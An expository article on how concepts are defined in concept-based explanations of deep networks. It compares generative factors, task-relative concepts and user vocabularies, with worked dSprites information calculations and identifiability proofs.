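# What counts as a concept when explaining deep networks: generative factors of the data or concepts relative to a task

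## Background: concepts, generative factors and tasks

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into an answer, such as the bird's species, by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between units, but nobody can tell the reasons for an answer by reading those strengths. A concept-based explanation gives the reasons in terms of concepts, which are properties of the input that a person can name, such as the colour of a wing, the shape of an object or a bone spur in an x-ray. The network's task is the question it answers about the input, and the label, written y, is the correct answer.

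Researchers have not agreed on what a concept is. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) reviewed work published between 2017 and mid-2023 and sorted the very different definitions they found into four types: attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar samples that a network forms during training, typical training examples or parts of them, and phrases from a written description of a class.

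### Why pixels were not enough

Earlier methods explained a network's answer with saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the network's output for a given class. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a picture of a red sports car that a network tags as "positive". The map highlights pixels on the car, but the same pixels show that the object is red, that it is sporty and that it is a car, so someone who has seen only the map cannot predict how the network would tag a red van or a grey sports car.

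Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested saliency maps in a case where the right answer was known. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, printed a caption in each, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. They then ran each network on pictures without captions to see whether it depended on the object or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) adds that people almost always got the answer right when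 they had concept scores instead. In the experiment as Kim and colleagues describe it, however, the workers saw only saliency maps, and the researchers compared the concept scores with the known answer themselves. The experiment is good evidence against the maps and evidence that the scores contain the right information, but it doesn't show how well people can interpret the scores.

### Concepts after training and concepts by design

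The scores came from a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same work. It applies to a network after training and leaves the network unchanged. An analyst collects some pictures that show the concept, say striped things, and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations a(x), the outputs of the units in one chosen layer for input x. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v at right angles to its dividing plane, on the striped side, is the concept activation vector, the direction in which activations become more typical of striped pictures. To learn whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the analyst computes for each zebra picture

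S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where h is the network's raw score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations, and ∇h is its gradient, the list of its rates of change. S(x) is positive when a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this holds.

Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, they found that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines, and the concept "female" for aprons, although gender was not among the classes the networks had learned. The analyst can choose any concept that pictures can illustrate. Under TCAV, the score depends on the class but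 the vector v does not, so asking about a different class can change which concepts matter without changing the vectors that represent them.

The other route is to build the concepts into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one unit per concept, and trained it on examples that came with concept labels c as well as the task label y. A concept bottleneck model first computes predicted concepts ĉ(x) from the input and then computes its answer, f(ĉ(x)), from those predictions alone. In the version that trains both steps jointly, training minimises the sum over all examples of

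ℓ_task(f(ĉ(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ ℓ_concept(ĉⱼ(x), cⱼ).

The first loss penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises wrong values of each concept j. The positive number λ sets how much concept errors count relative to task errors. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches that of fitting the concepts first and then training f on the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues also trained the two steps independently, with f learning from the true concept labels.

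The design lets users intervene on the model's concepts. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that one entry of ĉ(x) and get a new prediction. The joint model lost little or no accuracy in the two applications that Koh and colleagues tried. On 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, it graded arthritis with a typical error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for a standard network. On 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes/no attributes, it misidentified 19.9% of birds, against 17.5% for the standard network, though the independently trained version misidentified 24%.

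Both lists of concepts were already related to the task. Radiologists use the ten clinical concepts to assign the grade that the model predicts. The bird attributes were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If the annotations gave more than half of the crows black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. Those labels describe the species, which the model has to predict, more than any one photograph.

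*CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces bottleneck models to attribute-based methods from 2009. Early bottleneck models needed a person to annotate the concepts in every sample, but models that learn to match images with text, above all CLIP, have since removed that need. Another weakness remains. *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the task depends on something missing from the concept list, the model either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in its concept units. The second outcome is usually called concept leakage. For example, a unit labelled "wing colour" may also carry information about something else. Good concept predictions do not rule out leakage, since a unit can predict its own concept perfectly and still hold other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant with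 an added predictor that estimates each unit's value from its concept. The value of a unit with extra information could not be predicted accurately this way.

### Data as the product of a few factors

A separate line of research started from the data rather than from a particular question. It assumes that a small number of variables produced each observation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a process that first draws a list of values z from a distribution P(z) and then draws the observation x from the conditional distribution P(x|z). If z determines every pixel, the second step is a function, x = g(z). The entries of z are the generative factors, such as an object's shape, its position or the lighting. This description involves no task. Locatello and colleagues list independence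 from the task at hand and usefulness for many later tasks among the properties that researchers had wanted from a code that recovers z.

Structural causal models give such assumptions an exact form. A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each,

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Paᵢ, Nᵢ),

where Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ and Nᵢ for random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The arrow marks a direction: changing a cause changes its effect, and never the reverse. An intervention, written do(Xᵢ ← xᵢ), deletes the equation for Xᵢ, puts the constant xᵢ in its place and leaves every other equation as it was. (Correcting a concept in a bottleneck model is an intervention on the model only. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might help to predict arthritis without causing it.)

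Marconato and colleagues distinguish two senses of "disentangled", one for variables and one for representations. Variables are disentangled if intervening on some of them leaves the others unchanged, even if they are correlated. For example, if buyers of sports cars prefer red, colour and body type will be correlated in a collection of photographs, but repainting a car does not alter its body. A representation, meaning the internal code that a network computes from x, is disentangled with respect to the factors if each coordinate of the code carries information about at most one factor. If that factor is held fixed, changing the others does not affect the coordinate. Two coordinates may still carry information about the same factor.

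The usual tool for seeking such a code is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. One network, the encoder, takes x and returns a distribution q(z|x) over possible codes, in practice a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate. The VAE draws a code at random, z = μ + σε with ε standard normal noise, and passes it to a second network, the decoder, which returns a distribution p(x|z) over inputs and so attempts to rebuild x. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, added a weight β to one term of the training objective. The result is the β-VAE, which maximises

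L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here E is the average over codes drawn from the encoder, and log p(x|z) is high when the decoder rebuilds the input well. The prior p(z) is the distribution that codes should follow overall, normally a standard normal with independent coordinates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this input is from the prior, and is zero only when the two are the same. Setting β = 1 gives the plain VAE. The letter z now stands for a learned code, whereas in x = g(z) it stood for the true factors. The hope is that each coordinate of the code will match one true factor.

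One reason to expect this with β above 1 is that a larger β increases the penalty on information in the code. A coordinate that carries information about x must depart from the prior, and any departure is penalized. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained a plain VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The plain VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates, while the β-VAE used two. Reconstructions usually become blurrier with a larger β.

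Higgins and colleagues trained a model with β = 4 and ten coordinates on a larger set of hearts, ovals and squares. Two coordinates encoded position, one scale and two rotation, and the other five went unused. The researchers called the result good but not perfect. None of the five active coordinates encoded shape. The rotation coordinates also cycled once per full turn for a heart, twice for an oval and four times for a square, so their values depended on shape as well as angle.

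In a further experiment, Burgess and colleagues examined what such a model encodes when it cannot encode everything. They gave a simplified model the true factors of the images and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only where the object was. Scale had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because drawing an object a few pixels out of place makes the image match the original poorly. This ranking depends only on how the factors affect the pixels, and a person who wants to know whether the picture shows a heart would rank them differently. Even a model with ample capacity may not find the factors, since Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can find them from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

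### Three datasets

Checking a code against the factors requires data whose factors are known, and the simplest way to get such data is to generate the images with a program. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published *dSprites* for this purpose as a "unit test" of disentanglement. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. Five factors vary: shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (6 values), rotation (40), and horizontal and vertical position (32 each). The official list includes colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

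The *3D Shapes Dataset* of Burgess and Kim (2018), which most papers call Shapes3D, follows the same plan with coloured, three-dimensional scenes. The floor, wall and object each take one of 10 hues, and the object also takes one of 8 scales, 4 shapes and 15 orientations. These combinations give 480,000 images.

According to its official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, from MMLAB at The Chinese University of Hong Kong, CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes/no attributes such as "eyeglasses", "young" and "attractive". These attributes are labels for finished photographs rather than factors that generated them, and people often disagree about them. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators label faces independently. The two agreed at least 95% of the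 time on only 12 of the 40 attributes, and their agreement was essentially random on high cheekbones, pointed nose and oval face. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes 16 of the attributes as objective, 14 as semi-subjective and 10, including "attractive", as subjective.

Among these datasets, only dSprites and Shapes3D have exactly known generative factors. Kazhdan and colleagues consider CelebA's situation the normal one, because in most practical settings nobody has access to the process that produced the data, and annotators record the factors they perceive. They argue that such labels are already concepts, and say that the two lines of research had seldom been considered together despite their common aims.

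In *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) observe that the generative factors of a dataset stay fixed while the concepts that explain an answer vary with the task. For example, the task may change from deciding whether a heart is on the left to deciding whether it is in the top half. This is one reason to distinguish generative factors from concepts. Should the concepts in an explanation of a deep network be the generative factors of its data, or should the task define them, so that a new question about the same input can call for new concepts?

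## The competing definitions and the arguments for them

Published work defines concepts in at least three ways. Some researchers treat the generative factors of the data as the concepts, some derive concepts from those factors according to the task, and some start from the ideas a particular person already has.

### Three definitions

Write z = (z₁, …, zₘ) for the true generative factors of an input x, and c for the concepts in an explanation. The factor definition takes c directly from z. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, allow for other variables, the label among them, that cause the factors and so make them correlated. Good concepts recover the factors. People cannot understand every factor, so the definition singles out a subset z_I that the user does understand and requires

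c = z_I

up to changes that preserve meaning, such as reordering or rescaling. The subset stands in for the ideas in the user's head, which nobody can observe. Position and shape in dSprites are examples, and so, according to Marconato and colleagues, are hair colour and nose size in CelebA. The question put to the input plays no part in the choice.

The task definition treats the factors as raw material. In the model of Sinha and colleagues, the concepts are

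c = h(Aᵀz) + ε.

Each entry of the matrix A is the strength of one factor's influence on one concept, h is a set of non-linear functions, and ε is standard normal noise. The answer is a weighted sum of the concepts. Arrows run only from factors to concepts, so no concept causes another. Training fits A and h to one task, so a new task produces new concepts.

The same three researchers who proposed the factor definition proposed the vocabulary definition a year later. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues describe a model that turns an input x into an internal code m, and a person who turns the same input into a list v of the concepts they understand and can name. Under this definition, an explanation should use concepts that match v. The researchers now consider it a weakness of GlanceNets that the model is designed to match the factors rather than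 v.

The generative factors of the data can differ widely from the concepts in a person's vocabulary. A colour-blind person cannot distinguish certain wavelengths of light that helped to produce an image. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and instead see and name the colour red. Vocabularies also differ between people. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that the patient would not understand. Marconato and colleagues add that a person's concepts may depend on the task, such as making a diagnosis or deciding on a loan, so the vocabulary definition includes part of the task definition.

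The drawback of this definition is that someone has to find out what the person's concepts are. Crowd workers lack the expertise for medical images, and annotations collected from the web or from language models may mix the meanings of many people. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general annotations first and then adjusting the model with a few from that person, but they leave the problem open.

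### One image, two questions

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the task definition with dSprites, a dataset small enough for exact calculation. The answer to "Is there a heart on the left?" is yes if the shape is a heart and its horizontal position, which runs from 0 to 1, is below 0.5. An image of a heart in the lower left of the frame meets both conditions. For the same image, the answer to "Is there a heart in the top half?" is no, although every factor has the same value as before.

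Picking one of the 737,280 images at random gives log₂ 737,280 ≈ 19.5 bits of information, roughly the number of well-chosen yes/no questions that it takes to single the image out. A third of the images show a heart, and half of those hearts are on the left, so the answer is yes for one image in six. The answer therefore carries only

−(1/6) log₂(1/6) − (5/6) log₂(5/6) ≈ 0.65 bits.

Shape and horizontal position are enough to determine the answer. For the question about the top half, the answer is also yes for one image in six and carries the same 0.65 bits, but it depends on shape and vertical position. The table shows how many bits each of four sets of concepts carries about the image and about each answer.

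| Concepts | Image | "Heart on the left?" | "Heart in the top half?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five factors | 19.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Shape and horizontal position | 6.6 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| "Heart" and "left", as two yes/no concepts | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| "Heart on the left", as one yes/no concept | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

The five factors are enough to answer both questions, but about 12.9 of their 19.5 bits describe scale, rotation and vertical position, which don't affect whether there is a heart on the left. The single concept "heart on the left" contains only what that question needs, but it is almost useless for the other question. The 0.32 bits in the middle rows come from shape alone, since anyone who knows the shape is not a heart can answer no to both questions.

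### The case for fixed factors, and the case against

The most obvious advantage of fixed factors is that they can be reused across tasks. Matthey and colleagues chose the factor values in dSprites so that all the images would differ. The five values therefore identify a single image and are enough to answer any question that could be answered from it, including questions that nobody had in mind when the model was trained.

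Factors can also vary one at a time. To find out whether a network relies on horizontal position, an analyst can move the heart to the right, keep its shape, size, angle and vertical position, and see whether the answer changes. If the only available concept is "heart on the left", switching it off could mean moving the heart or replacing it with a square, and the two edits test different things. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *CoLiDR*, count this control among the benefits of learning factors. They also say that learning factors makes it easier to separate out confounds, which are unrelated features that would otherwise get into the concepts.

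The same researchers nevertheless reject factors as concepts, partly because factors can include irrelevant detail. In dSprites, each combination of shape and horizontal position appears in 7,680 images, all of which get the same answer to "Is there a heart on the left?" Knowing the heart's size or angle doesn't help a person understand why the network's output was yes. This counts against an explanation that lists every factor, but a model based on factors does not have to list them all. GlanceNets assigns each concept a weight for each class, and Marconato and colleagues note that one can drop the concepts that hardly affect the outcome.

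In *CoLiDR*, Sinha and colleagues use the example of hair to argue that one concept can draw on several generative factors and that several concepts can share a factor. CelebA labels faces with attributes such as "black hair", "blonde hair", "wavy hair" and "straight hair". If each attribute were a separate generative factor, two pictures that differ only in hair colour would come from entirely different distributions, even though both show the same straight hair. But "black hair" and "wavy hair" share whatever makes up hair, and blackness can combine with facial hair to help make up "beard".

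That conclusion is sound, but the example is stronger evidence against treating each annotated attribute as a factor than against defining concepts as factors. If hair colour is one factor and hair texture another, the four attributes are values of two factors, and a person can understand both. *GlanceNets* gives hair colour as an example of a factor. The example does show that annotated attributes need not match the factors one to one, so a model that trains one coordinate on each attribute may learn neither the factors nor the way people group them.

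If concepts have to be independent, as *CoLiDR* takes disentanglement to require, a model cannot represent hierarchical relations between them, such as black hair being a kind of hair. People's concepts also depend on one another causally. To adapt an example from Marconato and colleagues, someone who knows that hot metal glows would not accept "temperature" as the name of a quantity that could rise without changing the metal's colour.

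The factor definition works worst for "attractive". Sinha and colleagues describe attractiveness as subjective and made up of many underlying distributions, and argue for looking at those rather than tying it to one coordinate. Under the task definition, a model can combine factors into a score that predicts the "attractive" label, but people disagree about the label, so the score will reflect the annotators' taste, which may differ from that of the person reading the explanation. Only the vocabulary definition allows for this difference in taste.

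### Choosing factors or building concepts

The claim that concepts change with the task can mean two things. One is that a model selects different factors from its list for each task. It can use shape and horizontal position to answer "Is there a heart on the left?" and shape and vertical position to answer "Is there a heart in the top half?", and "shape" means the same in both. The other is that the model builds a new variable, "heart on the left", and replaces it with "heart in the top half" when the question changes.

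*AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a trained network and a large pool of concepts that a sparse autoencoder produced without reference to any task. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a long list in which only a few entries are active at once. *AnyBottle* then selects a set of concepts sized to the task, and uses fewer of them for easy inputs than for hard ones.

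Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define building in its purest form. They start from pixels and a target behaviour y, which may be the response of a person, an animal or a machine to an image, and they use no list of candidate features. Two images belong to the same class if

P(y | man(x = x₁)) = P(y | man(x = x₂)),

where man(x = x₁) means changing the pixels to those of image x₁ while leaving the rest of the world alone. The concept, which they call the visual cause of the behaviour, is the variable that records which class an image belongs to. They contrast this with feature selection, which picks the best features from a list of plausible candidates.

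If the task only chooses among existing factors, the factor and task definitions are nearly compatible, because a fixed set of factors with a separate selection for each question satisfies both. The main disagreement is over whether the task can also build new concepts by combining factors, which some questions require. Many concept-based models compute the answer from a weighted sum of the concepts. With suitable weights and a threshold, "heart" and "left" are enough to detect a "heart on the left". But no weighted sum of the two can answer "Is there a heart on the left or some other shape on the right?", because being on the left counts towards yes for a heart and against it for a square. A weighted sum of two built concepts, "heart on the left" and "other shape on the right", can answer the question, and neither concept is the same as the answer.

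### When a concept only restates the label

For the simpler question of whether there is a heart on the left, however, the merged concept "heart on the left" is the answer itself, so citing it explains nothing. The separate concepts "heart" and "left of centre" give reasons that a person can check one at a time. If the network says yes to an ellipse on the left, a user can see that it got the shape wrong and correct that entry, whereas with the merged concept the user could only overrule the answer.

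This is a serious problem for the task definition, because a merged concept can be the best possible one by the usual measures of relevance to a task. The information bottleneck is a method that looks for an intermediate variable c that carries much information about the label y and little about the input x. It maximises

I(y; c) − b · I(x; c),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one variable carries about another, and b is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price of information about the input. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, examine the case in which the input fully determines the label, as it does in most classification problems. Since c comes from x, it cannot carry more information about y than about x, so I(y; c) ≤ I(x; c). It also cannot carry more information about y than y contains,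 which is H(y) bits. The objective can therefore never exceed (1 − b) · H(y). An exact copy of the label reaches this limit whatever the value of b.

In the heart example, a set of concepts scores lower the more information it carries beyond the label. With b = 0.1, the copy scores 0.59, the pair "heart" and "left" scores 0.46, shape with exact horizontal position scores −0.01, and all five factors score −1.30.

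Kolchinsky and colleagues claim only that the method cannot distinguish trivial optimal variables from interesting ones, not that every optimal variable is trivial. They also trained a network on handwritten digits and made it compress further than the ten digit classes. One run put eight of the digits into a single group and gave 1 and 7 a group each, rather than grouping digits that look similar. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

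Under the definition of Chalupka and colleagues, the concept is also the same as the label if each image settles the answer to a yes/no question. The probability of yes is then either 0 or 1 for every image, so there are exactly two classes of images, one for each answer. When the behaviour is uncertain, so that some images make it more likely than others, there can be more than two classes, and the concept can be more informative than a yes or no.

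Tests of completeness do not detect the problem. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a set of concepts as complete to the extent that one can recover the model's prediction from the concept scores. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure the shortfall as the smallest error that any function of the concepts makes in reproducing the model's output, which is zero when a concept is a copy of that output.

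Kůr and colleagues also consider a stricter requirement, that the concepts can be used to reconstruct the activations of a whole layer. They prove that if the reconstruction error is small, the shortfall in completeness is small too, provided that small changes in the layer cause only small changes in the output. A concept that copies the output would normally fail this test, because a layer holds far more information than the output. But the task may not need the extra information, so requiring it brings back much of what the task definition was meant to remove.

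In the model of Sinha and colleagues, the concept with the largest weight for "heart on the left" drew mainly on shape and horizontal position. They count this as a success because those are the two relevant factors, but a copy of the label would pass the same check, since it depends on the same two factors. Their training penalises concepts that cannot jointly be mapped back to the factors. This discourages the whole set from collapsing into the label, but any single concept can still become a copy of it.

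Concept labels can cause something similar without any merging. Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a bird species the same 112 attributes, by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model can therefore score 100% on the concepts by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, without detecting a beak or wing. Together, the 112 attributes carry no more information than the species name, which is at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits.

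To test how well a model could identify species from visible attributes, Saralajew and colleagues returned to the original annotations, which describe individual photographs. These matched the species-level labels for only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Classifiers given only a photograph's own attributes identified the species correctly at most 37.5% of the time, whereas reported accuracies for widely used concept-based models exceed 70%. A network might exceed 37.5% using visible attributes, because only one worker annotated each photograph, with some errors, and a network may detect gradations that yes-or-no labels omit. Still, the gap is so large that the attributes alone are unlikely to account for the higher figures.

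### What a task requires and what a network uses

The question about a heart on the left depends on shape and horizontal position, but a network trained to answer it may use something else. If every heart on the left in the training images happened to be small, the network could do well by checking size. An explanation in terms of position would then be false, even though position is relevant to the question.

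The main example in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* illustrates the difference. A hidden coin toss decides whether an image contains a vertical bar and also makes the target behaviour more likely. A second toss decides whether the image contains a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar also makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but only the horizontal one causes it, because drawing a vertical bar into a finished image does not change the coin toss behind it. Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a spurious correlate. They prove that, apart from a negligible set of exceptions, images that predict the behaviour equally well also have the same effect on it. An experimenter can therefore group images by prediction first and test one image from each group.

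Now suppose someone trains a network to predict the behaviour from such images. It will probably learn to respond to both bars, since both help predict the behaviour. Drawing a vertical bar into an image will then change the network's output, so the vertical bar is a cause of the network's answer even though it is not a cause of the behaviour. An explanation of the network therefore has to mention the vertical bar, which an explanation of the behaviour should leave out. This makes "relative to the task" ambiguous, because concepts can be defined by the true label y or by the network's own output. Concepts defined by y describe the problem, and only those defined by the output can explain why the network answered as it did.

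Saralajew and colleagues found such a mismatch in networks trained on birds. They limited a network so that it computed each concept score from a small patch of the photograph, which let them trace the evidence behind each score. Accuracy at predicting the species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the information about species had come from outside those patches. Even with this limit, networks trained on species-level labels used the bird's head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail. In concept embedding models, a variant of the bottleneck model that represents each concept with a vector, the scores barely changed when the researchers covered the part of the bird that the concept describes. If the score for a curved beak tracks the species instead, a user who corrects it after looking at the beak changes something other than what its name suggests.

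Networks also retain much information that the task does not require. When Kolchinsky and colleagues trained their digit network in the ordinary way, with no penalty on information about the input, one hidden layer kept about 8 nats of information about the image, although naming one of ten digits takes only about 2.3. Some of that information may have had no influence on the answer, so an analyst who finds a generative factor in a hidden layer still has to check whether changing it would alter the output.

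### Concept alignment

People may not be able to understand a concept even if it correctly describes what a network uses. Marconato and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness, the match between an explanation's concepts and the network's internal code, from alignment, the match between those concepts and a person's. They define alignment by imagining a person who has a knob for each factor they understand. The person turns one knob at a time, watches how the code changes, and tries to work out what to name each coordinate.

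A code is aligned with the factors if each coordinate mⱼ that is meant to be readable has the form

mⱼ = tⱼ(z_π(j), Nⱼ).

Here π(j) is the number of the one factor that coordinate j follows, tⱼ is a function, and Nⱼ is noise that is independent of everything else. Every factor the person understands must have at least one such coordinate, and the code must meet two conditions:

- Disentanglement: no factor other than z_π(j) affects mⱼ.
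- Monotonicity: as z_π(j) increases, the average value of mⱼ over the noise either always increases or always decreases.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to the usual notion of a disentangled representation, so alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement. A coordinate that records horizontal position as |x − 0.5|, the distance from the centre, shows why the second condition, monotonicity, matters. It depends on only one factor, so it is disentangled, but it has the same value for hearts at 0.2 and 0.8 and can't be used to tell whether a heart is on the left. A coordinate that assigned the 32 positions to 32 numbers in scrambled order would lose no information, but a person turning the position knob would see the value jump about and could not predict the next one. Monotonicity still allows the axis to be rescaled or stretched, which causes neither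 problem.

Squares, ellipses and hearts have no natural order, so "increasing" the shape means nothing. To handle such cases, the definition has a version for blocks, in which a block of coordinates may encode a block of factors together. For example, three yes/no coordinates can encode the three shapes, and an angle and a distance can encode a position in two dimensions. The factors must be recoverable from the average code, and a person must be able to predict how the code will change. User studies would be needed to test whether people can do this. Marconato and colleagues expect that people would struggle with a block that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky.

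By these standards, the merged concept "heart on the left" is not aligned with the dSprites factors. It mixes two of them, and it also fails the block version because a single yes or no is not enough to recover both the shape and the position. But the same definition also applies with a person's vocabulary v in place of z. If someone has "heart on the left" as a single idea, a coordinate that tracks it is perfectly aligned with that idea. Alignment therefore defines "match" exactly but leaves open what the concepts should match, and the three definitions disagree about that.

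Explanations also don't need perfect alignment. People communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and concepts that never appear in an explanation need not be aligned at all. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts apples into ripe and unripe. Its concept of colour has to match the user's for red, but perhaps not for blue, since apples are never blue. The task therefore also determines which parts of a vocabulary have to match.

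### How recent work defines "concept"

Recent surveys and frameworks define concepts differently. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, require a concept to be understandable to people, shared by many inputs and "directly relevant to task prediction". The last requirement makes their definition depend on the task. For example, the vertical position of a heart is a concept when the task is to tell whether the heart is in the top half, but not when the task is to tell whether it is in the left half. They also say that one of the main weaknesses of bottleneck models is the assumption that concepts are independent of each other.

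*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes that several definitions exist and adopts one in which a concept is a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human defines. This is close to the vocabulary definition, but the human may be the author of the attribute list, who is not always the reader of the explanation.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* treats concepts as generative factors of the data. It describes an input as the product of concepts c and nuisances n, through a distribution p(x | c, n), and the two differ only in that the concepts have been labeled. The rotation of a heart is therefore a concept if annotators recorded it and a nuisance if they did not, whether the question is about rotation or position.

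Kůr and colleagues define a concept as any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. "Heart", "left" and "heart on the left" all qualify, as do the label itself and countless functions without names. This broad definition allows them to prove results that hold for many methods, but it does not determine which functions belong in an explanation.

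## Proofs about which concepts can be recovered from data

Someone who defines concepts as generative factors still has to find those factors, usually from images alone or from images with labels for one task. Researchers use proofs about identifiability to determine whether this is possible. A concept is identifiable if any two models that fit the data equally well must agree on it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

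Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, state the general form. Let P_θ be the distribution of observations under a model with settings θ, and write θ ~ θ′ when two settings differ only in harmless ways. The settings are identifiable up to ~ if

P_θ(X) = P_θ′(X) implies θ ~ θ′.

The condition compares whole distributions, which in effect assumes unlimited data, so more data of the same kind cannot make a concept recoverable if it fails the condition. Even a concept that meets the condition may be hard to learn, because training on a finite sample can end in a bad solution.

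### Two factors and a rotation

Take images in which only two things vary, an object's size z₁ and its brightness z₂. Let both be independent standard normal variables, with zero as the average, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. A second program could draw u₁ and u₂ from this distribution, compute z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2, and render the picture. It would produce every image with the same probability as the first program, so nobody could tell from the images alone which program made them. Yet in the second program, raising u₂ alone makes the object both larger and brighter.

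The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues extends this to almost any independent, continuous factors. Suppose there are at least two factors and their joint density is the product of their separate densities. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

In other words, every new coordinate depends on every old factor. The proof turns each case into the Gaussian one:

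1. Replace each factor with its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard normal one.
3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the factors, and infinitely many matrices are suitable for it. With two uniform factors and the 45-degree rotation, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) after step 2, (0.91, 0.91) after step 3 and (0.82, 0.82) at the end, so changing only the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both final coordinates.

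A code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and the images fit both descriptions equally well. A method that receives only images must therefore fail in at least one of the two cases. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not help. Specialists in separating mixed signals had known of similar obstacles since 1999. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit way to build the completely mixed alternative.

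They proved the theorem only for independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones. The theorem also requires continuous factors, and those in dSprites are discrete. A cruder argument covers dSprites. Each image has a unique combination of factor values, so shuffling the combinations among the images in any way gives another list of "factors" that fits the dataset just as well. A person would reject the shuffled list because neighbouring positions would belong to unrelated pictures. This preference is sensible, but it comes from the person rather than the data.

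An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs one in its model to select a particular solution, and that the bias must also suit the dataset for that solution to be the true one. They leave open that the search could succeed in practice, since real processes may have structure that a good bias can exploit.

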